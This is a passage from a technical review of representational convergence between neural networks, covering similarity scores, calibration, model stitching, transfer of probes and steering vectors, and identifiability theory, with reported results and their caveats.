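The comparison uses the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the inputs with the smallest total length. An algorithm can build this tree by going through the pairs of inputs from closest to farthest and adding a link whenever it joins two unconnected groups. A tree on n inputs has n − 1 links, and the score is the fraction of those links that two models share.

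For example, the trees for the four-point models A and C from the discussion of similarity scores both link cat to dog and car to truck. Model A's third link is longer and connects the animals to the vehicles, either from dog to car or from cat to truck. In model C, the stretched version, the third link runs from cat to car. The trees share two of their three links, so the overlap is 0.67.

All 204 pairs of vision and language models shared more links than chance would predict, even after calibration. The overlap generally grew with model size, and pairs with a high mKNN nearly always had a high tree overlap too (rank correlation 0.968). You et al. concluded that convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods.

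They then checked whether the models also agreed on the lengths of the links they shared. They weighted each shared link, whether between neighbours or in the tree, by exp(−|log(a/b)|/τ), where a and b are its lengths in the two models after adjusting for overall scale. The weight is 1 when a and b are equal and drops as they diverge, faster when the strictness setting τ is smaller.

| Strictness (τ) | Weight of a link that is 10% longer in one model | Agreement left, neighbours | Agreement left, tree |
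|---|---|---|---|
| lengths ignored | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

At the setting in the last row, a link has to match to within about 1% to keep a third of its weight. As a rough check, suppose that the lengths of shared links differ by about 17% on average and that these differences follow an exponential distribution. The remaining agreement would then be about 86%, 38% and 6%, close to the measured figures for neighbours. So the drop to 5.8% is compatible with distances that are similar but rarely equal. This may still be weak evidence of shared geometry, because even unrelated points tend to lie at similar distances in spaces with many dimensions.

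You and colleagues acknowledge that a stricter score is bound to be lower, so they put more weight on how scores change with model size. As they required closer agreement on distances, the rise in scores with model size flattened, both for neighbours and for the tree. They found a similar pattern with a different distance measure and with 143 pairs of video and text models.

They describe their result as "structure over geometry", where structure means which inputs are linked. Distances are also relations among inputs, so convergence in either links or distances is structural in the broader sense. Neighbour relations and tree links converge more clearly than distances do.

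### How much the tree adds

Shi and colleagues propose a ranking of kinds of agreement by strength, which they call a lattice, and it also covers trees. Two models that agree on the order of all distances must have the same tree and the same neighbours. But trees and neighbours are on separate branches of the lattice below that order, so two models can have the same tree but different sets of ten neighbours, or the same ten neighbours but different trees.

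A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and these links make up at least half of the tree. In model C, they make up all of it. Shi and colleagues examined 136 pairs of vision and language models and found that about 88% of the shared tree links were nearest-neighbour links. They concluded that tree overlap mostly measures the same thing as mKNN with k = 1.

The 88% is only slightly more than links picked at random would have given, because nearest-neighbour links made up about 85% of each language model's tree. The remaining links, which join separate clusters of neighbours, are a better test. The models shared between 1.6% and 3.5% of these, depending on the layer, compared with about 0.1% by chance. The agreement beyond nearest neighbours is therefore above chance but small, and the researchers could not establish that it grows with model size.

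### When calibration reverses a trend

The dispute over distance geometry depends heavily on calibration, and Shi and colleagues found a problem with calibrating the highest score across layers. Unlike the chance level of mKNN, which is the same at every layer, the chance level of CKA depends on how many directions a layer's representations spread over, so it can vary a great deal within one model. When the captions are shuffled, the highest CKA comes from the layers with the highest chance level, which may not be the layers where the real agreement is highest.

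In most sizes of BLOOMZ, a fine-tuned version of BLOOM, the chance threshold was highest in the first two layers, while real agreement mostly peaked near the last layer. From the smallest model to the largest, the average real agreement score rose from 0.336 to 0.384 and the threshold rose from 0.135 to 0.184. Subtracting the threshold from the score removed the growth. But at the layers where real agreement peaked, the threshold stayed between 0.107 and 0.121.

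To see how much this matters, they compared 17 vision models with four families of language models. The table gives the average rank correlation between CKA and the size of the language model, where 1 means a larger model always scored higher.

| Language models | Highest layer pair, raw | Highest layer pair, calibrated | Middle layers, calibrated | Last layers, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
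| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 | 0.70 | 0.92 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.56 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.80 |

When the layers were fixed in advance, CKA rose with model size in all four families, even after calibration. This is the best evidence so far that agreement on distances might be growing too.

Mismatched layers do not fully explain the reversal in LLaMA-1, however. The highest chance level and the highest real agreement both lay in the late layers, where the chance level rose by 0.033 and the real CKA score by only 0.014. Shi and colleagues expected that calibrating each pair of layers separately, before taking the highest score, would preserve the upward trend, but the trend was still −0.88.

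The samples are also small. LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA had three model sizes each in the sample, too few for a trend in either family to be statistically significant. The researchers recorded in advance their prediction that calibration would weaken the trend in Pythia, a family of models built for research, but calibration barely weakened it. This result can be reconciled with their theory, because Pythia's real scores grew much faster than the threshold.

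Most of these studies follow Huh and colleagues in capping unusually large activations before comparing models, and this minor step can reverse the result. With the cap, both CKA and mKNN rose with the size of BLOOMZ at the middle layers, with correlations of 0.70 and 0.84. Without it, both fell, with correlations of −1.00 and −0.92. The convergence of neighbour relations, which had seemed secure, is therefore also sensitive to how researchers prepare the data.

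Shi and colleagues also had trouble reproducing the contrast that started the argument. Across 187 pairs of models, the correlation between CKA and the rank of the language model fell only from 0.50 to 0.40 after calibration, while the correlation for mKNN stayed at 0.51. Gröger and colleagues reported a fall from 0.86 to 0.45 for CKA. The two studies did not use identical sets of models, but why their results differ is still unknown.

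### Models of the same kind

Two vision models or two language models usually agree much more than a vision model and a language model do. In the tests by Koepke and colleagues, pairs of the same kind still had an mKNN between 0.35 and 0.62 in the collections of 1 million and 15 million items. They also used the written captions to compare the order of distances within ImageNet classes across six language models. The rank correlations were between 0.94 and 0.98, even between models from different families.

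Not every comparison gives such high figures. A small test of language models found similarity scores of up to 0.91 within a model family but only about 0.2 between families. It used debiased CKA, which is corrected so that unrelated representations score zero on average. These scores measure something different from the earlier ones, so the results need not conflict, but it is too simple to say that language models share a geometry.

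Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those able to solve more of 19 classification tasks were more alike in which images they represented as neighbours than the weaker models were.

### What is unsettled about distances

As of October 2026, the five papers agree that vision and language models share more neighbours than chance would predict, and that in the original experiment, broad neighbourhoods overlapped more when the language model was more capable. None finds that a vision model and a language model have nearly the same distance geometry.

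Researchers agree less about how the distances differ. One possibility is that distances are stretched but keep their order, which would lower CKA but leave neighbours unchanged, roughly the pattern that Gröger and colleagues reported. Shi and colleagues proved that two training objectives can produce this stretching in a simplified model. In real vision and language models, though, they found that after adjusting for scale and a constant offset, the best possible stretching accounted for at most about 0.1% of the original discrepancy. The models differ in which pairs are farther apart, not just in how much farther.

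It is still unclear whether this disagreement shrinks as models improve. Results at fixed layers suggest that it does, but results for the highest-scoring layers are mixed, and tests with strict distance matching suggest that any improvement is weak. Shi and colleagues say that the loss of the CKA trend still needs a test planned in advance, on a model family whose chance level grows at least as fast as the real score.

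## Joining separately trained models with a fitted map

A more practical test than a similarity score is to fit a map from one network's representations to another's and check what still works after translation. Two networks are linearly alignable if a linear map works well. Researchers judge the map in at least three ways: by its error in predicting activations, by whether one network's later layers can run on the other's translated output, and by whether a probe or steering vector still works after translation. A map can pass one of these tests and fail another.

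### Fitting a map and testing it

Researchers give the same inputs to both networks, collect their representations in matrices X and Y, and look for the matrix W that brings XW as close as possible to Y. Most use ridge regression, which penalises large weights in W. When X and Y are centred, the solution is W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY, where λ sets the strength of the penalty and I is the identity matrix. They then test W on inputs they didn't use to fit it.

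The last step is essential because these maps have so many free weights. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (2026) fitted maps with up to about four million weights (2,048 × 2,048) to 128 inputs. A map that large can usually fit its training inputs perfectly even if the networks have nothing in common. On held-out inputs, the maps still picked out the right match among 32 candidates 70–97% of the time, compared with 3% by chance. The best map involved Mamba, a language model with an unusual architecture, which had ranked lowest when the researchers compared nearest neighbours directly. This could happen if Mamba's representations are stretched relative to the others.

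Picking the right match out of 32 is a lenient test. A stricter one is R² on held-out inputs, which measures how much of the variation a linear map predicts. It is 1 for perfect prediction, 0 for a map no better than guessing the average, and negative for a worse one. *NinaXander* (2026) fitted maps between Pythia and RWKV, two language models with quite different architectures, and predicted about half of the variation both from Pythia to RWKV and from RWKV to Pythia.

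Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, found a similar figure for 11 language models from five families, but only on the kinds of input used to fit the maps. Maps fitted on questions from one domain had an average R² of 0.48 on new questions from that domain and −1.94 on the other eight domains, where their squared errors were almost three times as large as those from guessing the average. One map fitted on all nine domains did almost as well as the specialised maps, with an R² of 0.47, but fitting on eight domains and testing on the ninth gave −0.62. A good fit therefore shows that two models correspond on the kinds of input used to fit the map, but it may be little evidence that they correspond on others.

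A fitted map can have an excellent R² and still lose a distinction. The four-point model A from the discussion of similarity scores has a version with a faint third unit. Without that unit, no flat cut can separate the cat and car from the dog and truck. The best linear map from the two-unit version to the three-unit version predicts 99% of the overall variation but none of the variation in the third unit.

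### Stitching one network to another

Stitching tests whether a map between two networks preserves the information that the later layers use. Lenc and Vedaldi proposed the method in 2015, and in 2021 Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak used it to compare networks of the same architecture that differed in their random seeds or training. The researcher takes the early layers of one network (the sender) and the later layers of another (the receiver), freezes both, and trains only a simple linear layer between them. If the combined network is at least as accurate as the receiver alone, the two count as compatible at that layer. Bansal and colleagues argued that networks with very different internal representations would fail this test.

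An early result should have raised doubts about this. *Model Stitching* (Hernandez et al., 2022) found that feeding the output of a late layer of one network into a much earlier layer of another could still give high accuracy.

In *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) built cases where they knew the two networks used different information. They trained one network to recognise handwritten digits on randomly coloured backgrounds, so that only shape mattered, and another to recognise the background colour and ignore the digit. They then trained the stitch on images in which each digit always had its own colour. The colour network passed the test at every layer, and the combined network was more accurate than the digit network alone.

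To rule out the possibility that information about shape had leaked through the colour network, Smith and colleagues trained a network on plain patches of colour with no digit in them and stitched it into a digit recogniser. The combined network sorted the patches with 100% accuracy, compared with the digit recogniser's 99% on digits. Random noise also worked, but only if it came in clusters. Clustered noise stitched into a late layer of a network trained on ImageNet was also sorted with 100% accuracy.

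Smith and colleagues favour the explanation that the sender's representations were well clustered. If the sender has ten tight clusters with centres in general position, a linear map can send those centres to any ten places, so the stitch can move the red patches to where the receiver represents a 3. The labels used to train the stitch determine which cluster goes where. Accuracy fell as the researchers made the noise clusters more diffuse.

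Successful stitching is therefore evidence that the sender separates the labelled groups, but not that it uses the same features as the receiver to do so. The experiments with patches and noise depart from Bansal's method because they train the stitch on a task the receiver was never trained on, but the first experiment followed the method and was just as misleading.

Failure is also hard to interpret. Smith and colleagues couldn't stitch a network trained on ImageNet pictures with altered textures into an ordinary ImageNet network. Their best result was 49%, against a baseline of 76%. The representations might be incompatible, the network trained on altered textures might simply be weaker, or training might have failed to find a map that exists.

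*Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) attributes the problem partly to what the stitch is trained to match. Training it to produce the right outputs can be too loose, because the stitch can exploit quirks in the receiver. But it can be too strict to train the stitch to reproduce the receiver's activations, because some of the errors may lie in directions that don't affect the later layers. As a compromise, the paper proposes training the stitch to reproduce the receiver's processing from the joining point to the layer before the output.

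Language models are a harder test because they predict the next word or word fragment from tens of thousands of options, rather than one of ten classes. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, joined small and large models from the same family. They trained the maps to match activations, without labels, so Smith's objection applies less directly. They measured next-word loss, where lower is better.

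| Small and large model | Small alone | Large alone | Small feeding large | Large feeding small |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 3.60 | 3.14 | 3.99 | 4.21 |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 3.07 | 2.77 | 3.08 | 3.35 |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 2.52 | 2.36 | 3.28 | 2.73 |

All the combinations can predict text, which would be impossible if the models had nothing in common. But none predicts better than the smaller model alone, and only one does as well. All of these stitches fail by Bansal and colleagues' standard.

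### Carrying probes and steering vectors

Researchers can also map a single direction, such as a steering vector, from one model to another. A steering vector is usually the average representation of inputs with some property minus the average for inputs without it. Adding it to a model's activations pushes the output towards the property, for example by making the text more positive. An effect on the output shows that later layers respond to the direction, which a probe's success does not show.

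The forward map converts a steering vector from one model to the other, but converting a probe requires the transpose of the reverse map. In model C, the stretched version of model A, a displacement of (1, 1) becomes (1, 4), while a probe's weights of 1 and 1 must become 1 and 0.25, like those of the earlier readout.

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, applied both rules to three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, from the LLaMA, Qwen and Gemma families. They fitted the maps on neutral text and used them to carry over directions for truthfulness and positive sentiment. They measured how often a probe scored a random example with the property higher than one without it, which is 50% by chance. Carried probes kept 81–91% of the target model's own probe's above-chance performance. Carried steering vectors kept 44–93% of the effect of the target's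 own vector, a smaller share than the probe kept in 11 of 12 comparisons.

This suggests that the models agree more on where a property can be read than on how it influences the output, but the evidence isn't conclusive. The probes scored so close to the maximum that their losses look small, and they kept 65–79% on a scale that corrects for this. The maps also fitted the texts about truth and sentiment less well than neutral text, so some of the loss may come from the maps rather than the models.

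Armstrong and colleagues found that the choice of inputs used to fit the map mattered more than the size or family of the models. They built a direction for correctness from 50 labelled questions by subtracting the average representation of the wrong answers from that of the right one, then used it to choose answers in two question sets, ARC and TruthfulQA. The table gives the improvement from the carried direction as a share of the improvement from the target's own direction, along with the accuracy of a carried sentiment probe. The target's own probe averaged 89.5%.

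| Map fitted on | ARC | TruthfulQA | Sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics problems only | −66% | 15% | 57.5% |
| Ordinary questions from nine domains | 16% | 77% | 81.7% |
| The same, plus similar prompts from other datasets | 73% | 82% | 88.6% |
| The same, plus unlabelled prompts from the task itself | 88% | 98% | 89.6% |

A steering direction for refusing requests showed the same general pattern.

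The ARC figure in the second row is low even though the ordinary questions included 600 from ARC. Those questions came without answers. The correctness direction applies to a question followed by a candidate answer, and the map was not fitted on any text in that form.

A map fitted by ridge regression carries over a fraction s/(s + λ) of each principal direction of the source, where s is the total squared variation of the fitting inputs along that direction and λ is the ridge penalty. The map keeps nearly all of a direction when s is much larger than λ, and none of it when s is zero. For instance, a map from A to C fitted only on the cat and the car, which differ only in their first coordinate, would reduce any vector along the second coordinate to zero. Armstrong and colleagues turned this fraction into a score for how well the fitting inputs cover a given direction. Computing the score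 requires no labels from the target, and its rank correlation with successful transfer was between 0.45 and 0.71, depending on the tool.

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, tested far more directions. For each word, they computed the direction at a given layer that most increases a model's tendency to produce that word. They fitted a single rotation between two models on 6,000 words and used it to carry the directions for 300 other words from one model to the other. If the rotation works, pushing the second model along the carried direction for "dog" should also make "puppy" more likely, just as the model's own "dog" direction does. Across 56 pairings of language models from different families, the side effects of the carried and native directions had an average correlation of 0.78 at middle layers. The best linear map reached 0.85. The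 rotation did nearly as well, which shows that the models agree much more closely than a good linear fit alone would establish.

The agreement was weaker between language models and image classifiers trained without any text. A rotated word vector raised the score of the matching image class by only 23% as much as the classifier's own vector did. In the other direction, from classifier to language model, the figure was 20%. About two thirds of the effect on the classifiers was shared with closely related classes, so much of the transferred information was about the general category rather than the specific class.

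Other attempts at steering have been less successful:

- Chen and colleagues carried vectors that make a model answer in a particular language between two sizes of Gemma. The vectors worked well for some languages and hardly at all for others.
- Syed (2026), as Armstrong and colleagues recount, carried a direction for misaligned behaviour across four families. It did change the models' behaviour, but random directions changed it about as much.
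- Agarwal (2026) tested 20 ordered pairs of models. According to *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026), carried vectors had a win rate of 71.0%, compared with 68.0% for native vectors and 65.7% for the baseline. With so little room between the baseline and the native vectors, this can't show much about whether carrying works.

Closely related models may not need a map. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) applied probes from four base models, unchanged, to versions of those models trained further on another model's outputs. The scores changed by at most 0.011 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Because these models are so closely related, the result is weak evidence about independently trained ones.

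### Where the categories come from

The successful transfers are evidence that models share some categories. If a direction for positive sentiment found in one model also works in another, both models have a usable direction for a distinction that people draw. This is stronger evidence of shared categories than a match between the models' similarity tables would be.

But in each case someone had already chosen the distinction. Researchers labelled the reviews as positive or negative and the answers as right or wrong. Murphy and Brostow used many more units, but these were words or named image classes, which the models had been trained to produce. The map doesn't supply the distinction, since even a perfect linear fit carries over every division of the inputs by a flat boundary, whether or not either model uses it.

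Armstrong and colleagues tested whether the same direction could be found in the target model without labels, by taking the direction along which its representations of the task prompts varied most. On ARC, with prompts from 200 questions, this unlabelled direction did worse than using no direction (−14%), while the carried direction achieved 88% of the possible improvement. For sentiment, the unlabelled direction was 22 percentage points less accurate than the target's own probe. It did better on TruthfulQA, with 86% against 98%. So the target can contain a usable direction for a category even when that direction isn't the one of greatest variation. The carried probe found it because the probe had been fitted with labels in the source model.

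### Relative representations

Researchers can move a probe between models without fitting a map. In 2023, Moschella and colleagues proposed choosing a fixed set of inputs, called anchors, and describing every other input by its similarity to each anchor. With 300 anchors, each input becomes a list of 300 numbers, whatever the size of the network. In every model, the 17th number measures similarity to the 17th anchor, so a probe trained on these lists in one model can run unchanged in another.

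The method still depends on paired inputs, because every model must process the same anchors. It also requires closer agreement between models than a linear map does, because the usual measure of similarity is the angle between two representations, and a stretch changes angles. With the cat as an anchor, the dog's angle from it is 37 degrees in model A and 72 degrees in model C.

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, trained probes of this kind to predict the correct answer to a question from a model's activations just before it answered. They transferred the probes between six language models. On two-choice questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, the average score on the same 50-to-100 scale was 96.2 in the original model and 95.9 after transfer. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions,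 the average fell from 89.1 to 72.5.

The TruthfulQA result is a counterexample. Probes on the target models could separate right answers from wrong ones, so the distinction was present in both models. But its relation to the anchors differed between them, and the shared coordinates captured it poorly.

### Matching without paired examples

All of these methods identify which representation in one model corresponds to which in the other. If two models share a geometry, a researcher should be able to work out the correspondence from the shapes alone.

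*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents vec2vec, a method for translating between text encoders, which turn a passage into a single vector. The researchers train a translator on one collection of vectors from each encoder, with the two collections computed from different passages. The training has three main constraints. A second network learns to distinguish translated vectors from real ones, and the translator must produce vectors that it misclassifies. Translating a vector there and back must return roughly the original. Passages whose vectors were similar before translation must still have similar vectors afterwards. In the best cases, the cosine similarity between translated vectors and the correct ones was about 0.92, where 1 means the same direction.

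The translator is a nonlinear network, so its success doesn't show that the encoders agree up to a linear map. This kind of adversarial training is also unstable, and results were weaker for CLIP, which was trained on images as well as text. The method gives each passage a position in the other encoder's space without dividing the passages into kinds.

Schnaus and colleagues matched vision models to language models. As Ramidi and Scharp describe it, they treated the task as a quadratic assignment problem, which means finding the pairing of images and words that makes the two tables of relations agree best. If V holds the distances among ten image classes and L the distances among ten words, one version finds the ordering π that minimises the sum of (V(i, j) − L(π(i), π(j)))² over all pairs. Ten classes have 3,628,800 orderings, few enough for a computer to check them all, and the best ordering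 matched up to 100% of the classes correctly. Twenty classes have more than two quintillion, so larger problems generally need approximate methods. A classifier built with such a method and no labelled images was right on 51.1% of CIFAR-10 pictures, compared with 10% by chance.

That is impressive for a method that uses no paired examples, but it leaves almost half the pictures misclassified. The ten class names also came from the dataset, so the method matched names to groups of pictures but did not determine which ten groups were worth naming.

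A further limit is that symmetry can make the match ambiguous. The four points in model A form a rectangle, so 4 of the 24 ways of matching them to a second copy of A preserve every distance exactly. One of these swaps the cat with the car and the dog with the truck, and so labels every animal as a vehicle. All four keep the cat with the dog and the car with the truck, so the distances determine the two groups but not which one contains the animals.

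Real data are rarely so symmetrical, and a few known pairs can remove the ambiguity. In the rectangle, knowing the cat's match is enough. Ramidi and Scharp describe a study by Aho and colleagues in which a program had to match two new words to two new images by comparing their relations to concepts it already knew. It was right about 80% of the time with 21 known concepts and about 90% with 83, compared with 50% for guessing.

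## Why training leaves coordinates free, and when it fixes them

Training rarely determines the coordinates in which a network represents its inputs, so researchers need to fit a map between two networks to compare them. The remaining freedom depends mainly on the next step in the network. If that step is linear, many different representations lead to the same outputs. A nonlinear step leaves much less freedom, and under some conditions it forces the individual units of two networks to match.

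### One set of outputs, many representations

The last step of most networks is linear. The network computes a representation h(x) of the input x, then multiplies it by a weight matrix W, called the head, to get a score for each possible answer. For any invertible matrix V, the representation Vh(x) with the head WV⁻¹ gives exactly the same scores, because V⁻¹ cancels V.

Suppose a language model has two units and two possible next words, "oui" and "yes". Let V map the units' values (a, b) to (a + b, a + 2b).

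| | Original | After V |
|---|---|---|
| representation of a French prompt | (3, 1) | (4, 5) |
| representation of an English prompt | (1, 3) | (4, 7) |
| head weights for "oui" | (2, 0) | (4, −2) |
| head weights for "yes" | (0, 1) | (−1, 1) |
| scores on the French prompt | 6 and 1 | 6 and 1 |
| scores on the English prompt | 2 and 3 | 2 and 3 |

The first unit originally looks like a detector of French, with a value of 3 for the French prompt and 1 for the English one. After the change, its value is 4 for both, and the angle between the two representations shrinks from 53 degrees to 9. The new head compensates for these changes. For instance, the score for "oui" on the French prompt is 4 × 4 − 2 × 5, which is still 6. As Shi and colleagues point out, no amount of data can favour one version over the other, because their outputs are the same on every input.

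### What co-occurrence statistics fix

The mathematical argument for the platonic hypothesis concerns a case with less freedom than this. Huh and colleagues consider a contrastive learner, a network that learns to tell pairs of observations that occurred together from pairs drawn at random. It scores each pair by the inner product of the two representations. The best possible score for a pair is the logarithm of P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b)), up to an added constant. This ratio is how often a and b occur together divided by how often they would by chance. For example, if 1 picture in 100 contains an umbrella and 1 in 50 contains rain, chance would put both in 1 picture in 5,000. If 1 in 500 contains both, the ratio is 10 and its natural logarithm is about 2.3.

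At this optimum, the co-occurrence statistics determine every inner product. If each event produces exactly one photograph and one caption, and neither loses any information, the statistics are the same for photographs and captions, so a vision learner and a language learner would arrive at the same similarity table. Real captions lose information, so actual models can only approximate this.

Even in the ideal case, a rotation leaves the table unchanged, so the table doesn't determine the individual units. The statistics also don't determine whether the number for umbrellas and rain is high enough to put them in one category.

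### What equal outputs fix

Most language models and classifiers don't learn this way, but a weaker result covers many of them. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, studied models that compute a vector f(x) for each input x and a vector g(y) for each possible answer y, and make the probability of y proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)). GPT-3, BERT and ordinary image classifiers all have this form. If two such models give every answer the same probability on every input, and one further condition holds, their representations f and f′ differ only by an invertible linear map.

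The proof uses the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of two answers, a and b, which equals f(x)·(g(a) − g(b)). The two models give the same probabilities, so this number is the same for both, which gives one equation for each pair of answers. Let M be the number of units in the representation, and take M pairs of answers whose difference vectors are linearly independent. Their equations combine into Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x), where the columns of L and L′ are the two models' difference vectors. Both matrices are invertible, so multiplying f(x) by one fixed matrix gives f′(x) for every input.

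The further condition, called diversity, is that there are enough independent difference vectors, which requires at least M + 1 possible answers. GPT-2 meets it easily, with about 50,000 possible next tokens (words or pieces of words) and far fewer units. A classifier with ten classes meets it only if its last layer has at most nine units. The two-word model above does not meet it, because its probabilities depend only on the difference between its two scores. Two such models could agree on every probability and still differ by more than a linear map.

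When the condition holds, the two models' last representations can differ only by the matrix V, so they allow the same flat boundaries, but their units and distances can differ. The theorem does not cover earlier layers.

Separately trained language models don't have equal outputs in practice. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, measured how far such models' predictions differ using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the probabilities are identical. The predictions grew sharply more alike early in training, then sharply less alike. Later, the larger models slowly converged again, but the smaller ones did not. The models agreed more on frequent words and function words, such as "the", than on rare words and content words, such as nouns. So the premise of equal outputs is least accurate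 for content words, which name most human categories.

*When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proved that even nearly equal outputs don't guarantee similar representations. For example, two classifiers can both arrange their answer vectors g(y) around a circle, with each picture's representation pointing towards the vector for its label, but put the labels in different orders. If the answer vectors are long, both classifiers give the right label almost all of the probability, so their outputs are almost equal. But in general no linear map turns one order into the other. In a simulation, lengthening the answer vectors from 3 to 18 cut the KL divergence between the outputs from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the average canonical correlation between the representations never rose above 0.001.

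These two classifiers sort the pictures into the same groups but differ in which groups they place close together, which is the reverse of the structural reading. However, the groups match because both classifiers learned their labels from the same source.

Nielsen and colleagues also found a mild version of this in trained networks. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10 with only two units in the last representation. In one classifier, trucks lay between cars and ships, and in another, between cars and horses. The two had almost the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), but their representations had an average canonical correlation of only 0.55, so similar performance doesn't guarantee similar representations. The result is weaker evidence that networks with nearly equal outputs can have different representations, because the KL divergence between the two classifiers was about 1.1. Two units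 also leave little room to arrange ten classes, and in tests on artificial data, networks with wider hidden layers learned more similar representations.

The probabilities of unlikely answers contain much of the missing information. How a classifier relates trucks to horses affects the tiny probability it gives "horse" for a picture of a truck, but KL divergence gives little weight to differences in such small probabilities. Nielsen and colleagues defined another distance between outputs that counts them, and proved that two models must have similar representations, up to a linear map, when this distance is small. The proof guarantees similarity only when the distance is below 1/(2M), where M is the number of units in the representation. This threshold is 0.25 for two units and 0.00065 for 768, the width of the smallest GPT-2. For the two CIFAR-10 classifiers, the distance was about 1.55.

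In *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers*, Cifuentes (2026) studied a similar problem for world models, meaning internal models of how an environment responds to actions. One kind of world model has discrete hidden states and probabilities of moving between them. For some simple environments, two such models can make the same predictions though their states don't correspond even approximately. For a broad class of environments, if the hidden state is instead a vector that is updated by linear maps, the smallest models with nearly the same predictions all map approximately onto a common one.

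Shared behaviour can therefore fix a linear space without fixing a set of discrete states. Some discrete models are an exception. Cifuentes obtained a similar stability result for models in which the previous state, the action and the observation together determine the next state, under a mild assumption about how easily the states can be told apart. It is still an assumption that trained networks contain either kind of world model in its smallest form.

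### How training picks one version

If the outputs don't determine V, something else about training must. Shi and colleagues identified this factor for a linear autoencoder, a network that encodes its input with one matrix and reconstructs it with another. In one dimension, the encoder multiplies the input by a number e and the decoder multiplies the result by w, so the reconstruction is perfect whenever e × w = 1. Setting both to 1 works, but so does setting e to 2 and w to ½, which doubles every distance in the representation.

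Gradient descent changes e in proportion to w and w in proportion to e, so e² − w² stays constant during training if the steps are very small. A network that starts with e² − w² = 0 ends with e = 1, while one that starts with e² − w² = 3.75 ends with e = 2. In several dimensions, the starting weights can stretch some directions more than others, and more data does not undo this.

Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, removes the freedom to rescale. Of all the solutions with e × w = 1, the one with the smallest e² + w² has e and w equal. But rotating the representation leaves the total size of the weights unchanged, so weight decay fixes the distances in the representation without fixing its axes.

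Simulations confirmed the main predictions. Without weight decay or a similar constraint, no two runs agreed within the set tolerances on neighbours, distances or CKA, even in the limit of infinite data. With weight decay, runs agreed reliably when trained on at least 4,096 examples.

The second theorem concerns the training objective. Shi and colleagues compared two contrastive objectives, InfoNCE and the spectral contrastive loss, in a simplified model with a finite set of inputs. With enough data, inner products follow the logarithm of the co-occurrence ratio under InfoNCE and the ratio itself under the spectral loss. The logarithm preserves order, so both objectives rank pairs by closeness in the same order and give every input the same nearest neighbour. But the spectral loss compresses the larger distances. At one setting of the model, squared distances of 1, 2 and 4 under InfoNCE become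 1.26, 1.73 and 1.96 under the spectral loss.

This kind of order-preserving stretch could explain the findings of Gröger and colleagues. However, agreement on the order of all distances takes a great deal of data. None of 96 simulated pairs agreed on the full order of distances among eight inputs with 270 million examples, but 94 did with 17 billion. Even with about a trillion examples, the distances themselves still differed in every pair.

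Shi and colleagues also tested trained networks that don't meet the theorems' conditions, using CIFAR-5m, a much larger collection of images similar to CIFAR-10. They recorded their predictions in advance, and several failed:

- With weight decay and 250,000 images, all 96 pairs of networks agreed on distances and neighbours, as predicted. But all 96 pairs trained without it agreed on neighbours too, which was not predicted.
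- Starting from small weights worked as well as weight decay in the autoencoder, but not in these networks.
- All 64 pairs that compared the two contrastive objectives disagreed even about nearest neighbours after training on 500,000 images. The best order-preserving stretch typically removed only 15% of the discrepancy that remained after adjusting for scale and a constant offset. In the idealised model it removes all of it.

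The theorems show that networks trained on the same data can learn different distances if either their starting weights or their objectives differ. The result about weight decay held fairly well in trained networks. The result about objectives did not, and it also doesn't explain the differences between large vision and language models, since stretching the coordinates accounted for almost none of them.

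### When nonlinear units fix the axes

Most networks also apply a nonlinear function to each unit separately. A common one, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero. If a general linear change of coordinates is made before this function is applied, the next layer's weights usually can't compensate for it. Yamins and Nayebi's theorem on matching units builds on this fact and is the strongest theoretical challenge to the structural reading.

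Suppose network A has two units, z₁ and z₂, and network B has the units z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂. Before the ReLU, a linear map converts A's units exactly into B's, and another converts them back. The table shows what each network passes on after the ReLU as z₁ rises from −1 to 1 while z₂ stays at 1.

| z₁ | Network A passes on | Network B passes on |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | (0, 1) | (0, 0) |
| 0 | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
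| 1 | (1, 1) | (2, 0) |

A passes on the same values for the first two inputs, but B passes on different ones, so no function can map A's values to B's. A's output has a kink at z₁ = 0, where its first unit switches on, while B's output has kinks only on the lines z₁ + z₂ = 0 and z₁ − z₂ = 0.

A linear map can't smooth out a kink, so if networks A and B match linearly both before and after the ReLU step, their kinks must be at the same inputs. Each kink is where one unit's value before the ReLU is zero, and two linear functions that are zero at the same inputs are multiples of each other. So each unit in A must be a multiple of some unit in B.

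The argument covers only units that the task uses, meaning that inputs fall on both sides of the unit's kink and the next layer gives the unit some weight. Yamins and Nayebi measure how hard a task is for a layer by the fewest such units that a network of the same design can have there and still reach a given loss. The share of units that must match is at least this number divided by the layer's width. If a task needs 1,000 units and the layer has 3,072, the theorem guarantees matches for about a third of the layer's units.

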